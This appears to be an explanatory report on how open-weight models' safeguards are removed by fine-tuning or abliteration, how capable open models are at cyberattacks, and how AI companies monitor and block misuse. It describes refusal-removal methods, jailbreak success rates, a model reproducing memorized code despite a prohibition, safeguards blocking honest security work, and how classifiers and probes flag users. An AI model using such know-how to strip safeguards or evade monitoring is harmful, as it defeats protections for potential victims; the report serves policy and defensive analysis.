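Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals by further adjusting its weights, using examples in which it answers requests it used to refuse. The examples only have to change how the model responds to these requests, which takes far less training than it took to learn how malware works. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, cites a case in which fine-tuning cut a 70-billion-parameter open model's refusal rate to roughly 1% for less than $200.

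Abliteration suppresses a model's refusals without further training. Researchers have found that refusing depends heavily on a particular pattern of activity inside the model, which appears when a request looks harmful. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce this pattern, and the model then handles a harmful request much like any other. Most of the model's abilities don't depend on the pattern, so they survive.

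Removing safeguards can also make a model worse at harmless tasks. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from models in Meta's Llama 3 family using either fine-tuning or abliteration. Neither method changed the models' scores on multiple-choice questions much. But fine-tuning typically made their answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models, while abliteration left these answers about as good as before.

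Fine-tuning a model too aggressively to make it harmful can also make it much less capable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning one small Qwen model to be as harmful as possible lowered its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 59% to 18%. Such a model will produce malware on request, but the code probably won't work. The paper's main results therefore include only changes that lowered a model's score by no more than a tenth of its original value.

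### Losing the safeguards by accident

Most customisation has nothing to do with crime. People fine-tune open-weight models to work in minority languages, draft legal documents or take medical notes. Suppose a company fine-tunes one on thousands of old requests from its network administrators. The requests were all lawful, so every example ends with a helpful answer. This training rewards the model for answering and does nothing to preserve its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The customised model may get better at writing account-management scripts and also start writing password stealers that it would previously have refused to write. The company may not notice if it only tests the model on administrators' work.

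Hossain and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning models on harmless data. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, much lower than the 0.85 it averaged after deliberate tampering. The 0.35 is probably higher than harmless fine-tuning would typically produce, because the researchers tried many training settings and kept the most harmful result.

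Accidentally weakened safeguards matter more if a company shares its customised model. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that someone with honest intentions may publish such a model or offer it as a service, and so make it available to people who want to misuse it.

### The safety gap

A developer that tests a model only with its safeguards in place can badly underestimate what the model will do without them. Dombrowski and colleagues call this difference the safety gap. To measure it, they estimate the model's effective dangerous capability with and without safeguards, and subtract the first figure from the second. Effective dangerous capability is the model's accuracy on questions that test dangerous knowledge, multiplied by its compliance, the share of harmful requests it obeys.

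The table illustrates this with two hypothetical models. Each complies with 5% of harmful requests at first and 95% afterwards, while its accuracy falls by two percentage points.

| Invented model | Before removal | After removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646 | 0.611 |
| Weak | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 | 0.38 × 0.95 = 0.361 | 0.341 |

With safeguards in place, both models look nearly harmless, and the strong one scores only 0.015 higher than the weak one. The difference rises to 0.285 without them. Once a model obeys almost every request, its knowledge is the main limit on the harm it can do, so the gap grows as models become more capable.

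Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while altered versions complied with up to 95%. The gap between the original and altered models widened with size, as it did in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

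The accuracy scores probably understate the gap in knowledge between the smaller and larger models. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing alone would get about 25% right. A standard correction for guessing gives the smallest model about 0.40 ((0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75) and the largest about 0.80. After correction, the largest model's score is about twice the smallest's, rather than about one and a half times.

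The formula could also make models look more dangerous than they are. The accuracy questions are harmless, because publishing dangerous questions with correct answers would be a hazard. A model might do well on them and still do badly on a real malicious request, and choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than carrying out a break-in.

A model's safety gap doesn't measure how dangerous it is. If the strong model in the table had never had refusal training, it would score about 0.65 from the start and its safety gap would be zero. The score after the safeguards are removed matters more when deciding whether to release weights, while the gap shows how misleading a test with the safeguards in place would be. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no published tests by Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek that measured their models' dangers after an attempt to remove the safeguards. OpenAI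 did run such tests on its gpt-oss models, according to Bengio and colleagues.

### How reliably removal works

In May 2026 the Financial Times used free software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. The newspaper said this took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware, in an article The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). In the newspaper's tests with Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code to steal credit card details. Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

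Alice had published a more systematic test the month before. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, reports that the company abliterated six models and gave them 110 harmful requests, including some for malware and phishing pages. The altered models answered 96% to 100% of them. One model had refused every request before the change and answered every request after it, so its strong refusal training gave no protection. Alice has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious, but Tech Against Terrorism got similar results from its two abliterated models. Orr does not report how many of the answers were correct.

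Altered models that strangers have published online seem to be less consistent. Sokhansanj chose 20 of them to represent the main model families and sizes and gave each 50 unsafe requests. On average they complied with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. The 80.0% is lower than Alice's figure, perhaps because Alice altered all its models with a single effective tool, while the people who publish such models use many methods, sometimes badly. Sokhansanj also counted nonsensical answers as refusals and used different requests.

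In the broadest test, Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For every model, at least one kind produced a score above 0.74 on their scale from 0 to 1 while preserving most of the model's abilities. The models included five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had specially hardened.

The University of Waterloo's announcement of these results, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, makes the sample sound more impressive than it was. None of the 21 models had more than about 8 billion parameters, and the largest open models are hundreds of times bigger. Some were base models, which had little refusal training for tampering to remove. One chat model, from Mistral, already scored 0.64 before tampering. The results are still good evidence that small models can't keep their safeguards. In early tests on two larger models,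 of 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, tampering worked about as well or better.

### Counting the altered models

In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU. The July count of more than 6,500 models with removed safeguards fits this trend. Sokhansanj found 8,608 collections of model files by September 2025, but he searched for many more terms, including "uncensored" and "roleplay", so the lower figures for 2026 don't show a decline.

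All these counts depend on how people label their models. Some models described as "roleplay" may be for writing fiction, and some "uncensored" ones still refuse certain requests. The same altered model can also appear several times in different file formats. A single account hosted 1,593 of the collections that Sokhansanj found. But a search by label misses any altered model whose maker doesn't advertise the change. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that research on uncensored models has been held back because they are hard to pick out from the vast number of models on sites like Hugging Face.

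Download figures are also hard to interpret, because one person may download the same model many times and a single downloaded copy can serve many people. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of the altered models, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular unaltered Qwen model. The developer of the software that the Financial Times used gave the newspaper his own figures of more than 3,500 models made with it and 13 million downloads of those models. Altered models made up less than half a percent of the more than two million models on Hugging Face in September 2025, but a criminal needs only one that works.

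### Lawful users, closed models and costly hardware

People other than security researchers also have lawful reasons to alter a model. Police, for example, may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Several people on the social network X said they used abliterated models to make pornography, according to WYSU. The developer of the software that removes the safeguards argues that AI is a tool like a search engine, and that a handful of companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask. The complaint is reasonable when models refuse lawful requests, but the same software also serves criminals. On one cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get round a model's safeguards, and another user recommended the software.

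Bengio and colleagues expect that many users won't have the skill or motive to remove safeguards. But skill matters less now, because someone who can't alter a model can download a copy that someone else has altered.

Closed models share part of the problem when their developers let customers fine-tune them. The customer sends training examples, and the developer adjusts a copy of the model on its own machines. *Guardrails Under Test* cites an experiment in which a few dollars' worth of this training removed the safety behaviour from a commercial model. Developers can check the examples first, but Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can design examples that pass the checks. The developer still holds the altered copy, though, so it can filter the copy's output, see who uses it and shut it down.

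Hardware is the main obstacle with the strongest open models. The most common altered model in Sokhansanj's collection had about 8 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 16 gigabytes, which many home computers can handle, and compression reduces that further. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory.

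Altering the largest models requires expensive hardware, so most of the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face are small, and their safety gap is likely to be small too. A few altered copies of the largest models could matter more than all of the small ones. *Guardrails Under Test* calls the hardware requirement "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because a well-funded group could buy or rent the machines, and someone in a permissive country could sell access to an altered model.

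Removing the safeguards from a very large model is also harder and may damage its abilities. But someone has already done it to Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, which has about a trillion parameters. When Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, nobody outside the company knew whether its safeguards would be any harder to remove.

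## How capable are open-weight models at cyberattacks?

British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot published the weights. The model's safeguards never stopped it from trying to write an exploit or attack a network, so nobody had to remove them to use it for hacking. The harm such a model can do therefore depends mainly on how capable it is.

Government institutes, AI companies and independent researchers measured how capable open-weight models are at cyberattacks in 2026. They agree that these models trail the best closed ones and are improving quickly, but they disagree about how large the gap is.

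### Short tasks and cyber ranges

A short task tests one skill, such as finding the flaw in a small program. The tasks don't depend on each other, so an evaluator can set dozens at different levels of difficulty and get a fairly stable average.

A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. Experts build a simulated network and plant weaknesses that lead, one after another, to a goal. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords and spread from machine to machine. An early failure can block every later step. A model that does well on short tasks may still fail because it can't sustain a long plan.

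Ranges leave out much of a real attack. Those that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used in July 2026 started with the attacker already inside the network, so they did not test phishing or other ways of getting in. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The designers had also made sure that a route to the goal existed, which may not be true of a real network. A model that finishes such a range could probably take over a weak, unmonitored network, but the result does not show how it would do against a competent security team.

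### Four to seven months behind

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited people with one to three years of security experience, 19 suited people with three to ten years, and eight were for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt.

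GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's.

The lag was longer on the cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

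On this cyber range, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best closed models at hacking. So V4-Pro was at least seven months behind on the range, which is easy to miss in AISI's headline figure of four to seven months. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular skill or because it couldn't sustain a long attack.

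The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On those that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

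At these prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help if the model fails partly by chance, but much less if it gets stuck at the same step every time. Running the model privately would add hardware costs.

### Kimi K3 gets further

Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and was clearly better. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the cyber range The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the range in one of ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15. Four publicly released closed models had also finished it, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

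The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

K3 did less well at writing exploits. The institutes gave it all 41 tasks in ExploitBench, the public test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to arbitrary code execution (running any code the attacker chooses on the target). K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. A model with a 7% chance of success on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05), so K3 may be able to achieve it occasionally.

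The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal using the public versions would face those safeguards, while K3 attempted everything the evaluators asked. The difference between what a criminal could get from K3 and from a closed model may therefore be smaller than the difference in their scores.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training. The two models came out only two months apart.

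Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability nevertheless grew faster than the company expected. The largest gains came in the later stages of building an exploit, where GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found a similar increase in a test it published on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

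Finding a flaw is only part of a cyberattack, and GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

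In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic's assessment followed on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likens the model to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected defenders. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) identifies the comparison model as Mythos Preview, so these figures don't show that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the later Mythos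 5. It would take roughly 2,000 attempts per model to clearly distinguish a gap of two percentage points from chance.

Anthropic also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to show that a free rival is dangerous and that its own protections work. The finding about ability is still fairly convincing, because Anthropic was admitting that anyone could now download a model nearly as good as one it had restricted, and CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 highly. The comparison of safeguards deserves more caution, because Anthropic chose the techniques and may already have trained its own models to resist them. But other evaluators also found that GLM-5.3 rarely resisted, so Anthropic's tests aren't the only evidence that its safeguards are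 weak.

One of those evaluators, the AI security company Irregular, tested the published weights in 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used access to one application to reach internal services, coordinated work on several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the two sets of scenarios weren't identical.

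Irregular's count of three also includes any scenario that the model completed even once. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Counting any success may be the right measure for an attacker who can retry cheaply and unnoticed, but it overstates the model's capability when the first failed attempt alerts the victim.

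### From a published fix to a working exploit

Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Attackers can work backwards from the fix to the flaw and target people who still have the old version. The automated system that Google described in November worked backwards from a fix in this way. Doing so used to take considerable skill and time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it.

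The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to find an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. In each case, just opening a web page would have sent the attacker a file from the user's computer. Firefox now issues updates every week, so an attack ready within two days could still be used against people for most of the week.

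Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. But the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. An attacker starting from scratch would also have to pay for some of that preparation. If someone shared the finished setup, others would pay little more than the $1,000.

The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second flaw that nobody had made public. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it on 27 October. Later attempts should therefore be harder, and six successes in a row don't mean GLM-5.3 could break every future version.

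The researchers spent around another $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, but these failed. This result is consistent with GLM-5.3's fairly high score on ExploitBench, which uses part of Chrome, because ExploitBench supplies the flaw and tests one component, while an attack on the whole browser has to get through several layers of protection. Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might still succeed.

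The researchers described the work as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider hosting the model blocked it. A real attacker would also have to get victims to visit the page before they updated.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and better-defended networks

In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and promised the weights by 4 November (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it.

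AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports the strongest public test so far of an open-weight model's ability to attack a network. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with better defences than the earlier ones. Mythos 5 came out in June and is not Anthropic's most capable model, but AISI treats it as representative of the best closed models of that month.

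One of the new ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network with real-time antivirus software and patched machines. K3.1 Pro took it over completely in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, a difference of one success doesn't show that either model is better. Neither finished the hardest range, Zero Energy.

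K3.1 Pro refused nothing and needed no jailbreak, while AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that a successful run cost about $42 and that both models had standard security-testing tools. Those tools may help explain why Moonshot's cut didn't prevent the result. Getting through a company network can depend more on planning and stolen passwords than on writing new exploits, so a model that loses some skill at exploits can still be good at the rest.

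These results weaken one of the main objections to the earlier tests, that the networks had hardly any defences. A test network with antivirus software is still easier to attack than a network where people investigate alerts and disconnect the machines that caused them.

### Why evaluators get different answers

Evaluators estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind the best closed models by finding when those models first reached its score. Estimates for 2026 range from about four to seven months.

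| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the estimate rests on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, September, reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's cyber assessment | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Match with Mythos 5 on three new ranges | 4 to 5 months |

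The last figure depends on which date counts as K3.1 Pro's release. Mythos 5 came out four months before Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service and five months before anyone could download it.

CAISI and Epoch AI disagree only about how far GLM-5.3 is behind closed models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also ranks it first among open-weight models. The choice of tests could explain much of the disagreement. In AISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 looked almost three months further behind on ranges than on short tasks. An index that gives more weight to GLM-5.3's weaker skills, such as finishing an exploit, will produce a longer lag.

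A model may also score higher with more tokens, more attempts or software that suits how it works. AISI made no special effort to tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks that it slightly underestimated them. A company testing its own model has a strong incentive to make that effort, so Z.ai's scores may be higher than an outsider would get with a standard setup.

Some models may also have been trained on the test material. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code memorized from training had contributed to the answer. A model that has memorized the original code can identify what has changed, but this would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorized code even in tests that explicitly prohibited it. Irregular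 had seen closed models use memorized code too, so the problem probably distorts the scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

### Fewer months, but a wider gap

Open-weight models can fall further behind the best closed models in ability even as their lag in months shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best closed models gain two points a month on a test in one year and ten points a month in the next. An open-weight model that is eight months behind in the first year trails by 16 points. If the lag shrinks to five months in the second year, the open-weight model trails by 50 points.

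Something like this may have happened in the first half of 2026. AISI found in July that the lag had narrowed, but it was comparing GLM-5.2 with closed models from November and February. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 was still more than 17 steps behind the best American models.

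Counting steps is a rough measure of ability because some steps are much harder than others. CAISI instead combines results from many tasks, accounting for each task's difficulty. On its scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4, so a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 4, or a 71% chance. The scale makes it possible to compare gaps at different dates, though UK AISI and CAISI caution that Kimi K3's position was less certain because it came from ExploitBench alone.

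By December, AISI judged that open-weight models still trailed closed ones by about the same number of months, though their ability had risen. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which suggests that open-weight models repeated much of the spring's jump. Closed models had improved further by then, but that doesn't protect a small business whose network an older model can already break into. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use the lag to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar help. A shorter lag leaves them less time, while a wider gap in ability gives them a larger advantage while it lasts.

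## How do companies detect and stop misuse of the chatbots they host?

Several checks protect a closed model such as Mythos 5, and each uses information the others lack. The company that hosts the model can also review a user's past requests, close the account or contact the police.

### One request, several checks

Suppose an intruder has taken control of a computer on a company's network and opens a coding agent that runs on a closed model. He asks for the account script and, an hour later, for a program that collects the passwords stored on the machine. AI companies don't publish exactly how their checks fit together, so this example is simplified.

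Companies can check a user's account before the user types anything, drawing on information that the text of a request doesn't contain. They can compare the user's payment details and internet address with those of users they have banned, and they know whether the user has proved their identity.

Next, an input classifier checks each request before the model answers. It would allow the account script, because administrators often request such scripts, but it would probably block the password collector. The classifier is a separate program, so it may still block a request whose cover story would get the model to help.

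The model may still refuse a request that gets through. It can use the whole conversation and, when it works as an agent, the files and command results. These might show that the computer belongs to a hospital's accounts department, which a classifier that checks only the latest message would miss.

While the model works, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the numbers that pass through the model, can check its internal activity. The probe may detect signs of password theft even when the request sounds harmless. An output classifier then checks the answer. This helps when a vague request produces a dangerous program, because the program didn't exist when the earlier checks ran. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic expanded both its classifiers and its probes after their study of 832 banned accounts.

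The last check covers many requests at once. Classifiers that run during a conversation have to be fast, so Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would also use more powerful ones afterwards to look for attempted jailbreaks. These later checks may reveal an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google once detected a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy Gemini's reasoning ability into another model, though any one of them could have passed for an ordinary question. OpenAI uses "safety summaries" of earlier context to help ChatGPT recognise harmful intent that develops over several conversations.

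To check past conversations, a company has to keep them, which users may not want. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, which warns businesses that safety monitoring now comes close to potential government visibility. Anthropic exempts some organisations and is preparing a system that will let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, though Anthropic's reviewers would presumably still need some way to read flagged conversations.

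### Why most alarms are false

Malicious users are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags honest people. As an invented example, suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. A second check then keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones.

| | Malicious accounts | Honest accounts | Share of flags that are right |
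|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | |
| After the detector | 95 | about 5,000 | under 2% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 100 | about 46% |

If the company banned everyone the detector flagged, it would close about 5,000 legitimate accounts to get rid of 95 malicious ones. Staff could review every flagged account instead, but at ten minutes each that would take about 850 hours. Reviewing only the accounts left after the second check would take 31 hours.

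The second check works this well only if it uses different information from the first. A check that looked for the same suspicious words would repeat many of the same mistakes. If it kept half of the false flags instead of 2%, only about 3% of the remaining flags would be right. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes how trained staff look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time before deciding what to do about a flag. The staff work under privacy rules that limit what they can see.

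Even the good version of the second check loses some attackers. About 14 of the 100 malicious accounts escape one check or the other.

Companies publish few of the figures needed to do this calculation for a real service. Forrester reports that, according to Anthropic, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a switch to an older model. That figure doesn't show how many of the switches were mistakes. But if the rate was close to 5%, and malicious users were even ten times as common as in the table, nearly all the interrupted sessions belonged to honest people.

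### Honest security work

In April 2026, Graham Helton asked Claude Code to help him find interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the question as a violation of its rules on cyber content, Helton (2026) recounts in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*.

Anthropic has since tried to interrupt fewer people. It sells one model in two versions, Fable for the public and Mythos for approved users. Fable's classifiers block penetration testing and exploit writing, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In September the company said that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with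 stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that in early tests in November, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. A user who got the full benefit of both changes would meet about a sixth as many blocks as before (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the previous version's, but the fall in blocks can't confirm this. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 blocks had stopped honest users and ten had stopped attackers. After a 60% fall, the 400 remaining blocks could include all ten that stopped attackers or none of them. Testing the claim requires sending the system requests known to be malicious and counting how many get through.

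Anthropic reports that a new classifier blocks one technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The report that helped bring about the US export controls in June had described this technique. The figure covers only that technique, which Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

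The technique may not have given attackers much. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that many weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had blocked the task out of caution, although the work was routine and defensive. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it used, which makes the claim easier for others to check.

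Independent researchers have mostly tested monitoring programs they set up themselves. Those of Pramod and colleagues did poorly at raising alerts at the right moment. The companies' own monitors may do better because they can also use account records and probes.

### Trusted access

Anthropic relaxes its cyber safeguards by different amounts in the three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program.

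| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

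Individuals prove who they are with an official photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must also show evidence of its skills and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This partly solves the problem of permission. Anthropic doesn't see each approval, but a registered company that lied about it would risk losing its access, and investigators would know whom to ask.

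Some requests stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data, and anything the user openly says is malicious.

The programme excludes some people with honest reasons to want access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. It also considers whether local law could force an applicant to hand over access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs, among other things, two testers with professional certificates and a business registration at least a year old. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has lengthened the wait for Red Team Access. Even two days is a long time for a company in the middle of a break-in, as Hugging Face was in July. Claude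 may also block work that an approved user's tier allows.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in April the company added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Members may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test.

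### Stolen accounts

An identity check happens once, so it doesn't stop someone who steals the account later. Verified accounts have weaker safeguards, which makes them more useful to criminals than ordinary accounts. Both companies therefore now have stricter login rules for their trusted users.

OpenAI gave existing individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber until 1 October 2026 to start using a hardware security key, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. The key is a small device that confirms a login only on the genuine website, so a password stolen through a fake page isn't enough to log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who don't comply can keep using ChatGPT but return to standard access.

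Anthropic requires members of its programme to replace their access keys at least every seven days, because anyone who copies a key can use it. A key stolen at a random moment therefore works for another three and a half days on average. From 15 December, Defense Access will stop allowing long-lived keys and will require logins that resist phishing. Red Team Access already requires such logins, as well as devices that the organisation controls and background checks on staff.

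These rules cover only the trusted programmes. The man who ran a botnet from a dental clinic's computers had 73 Gemini keys, probably stolen. A company has to detect keys like those from how people use them. A key that belongs to a bakery's website should be fairly easy to spot if someone suddenly uses it to write malware, but a key stolen from a software company would be much harder.

### Cloud firms, apps and routing services

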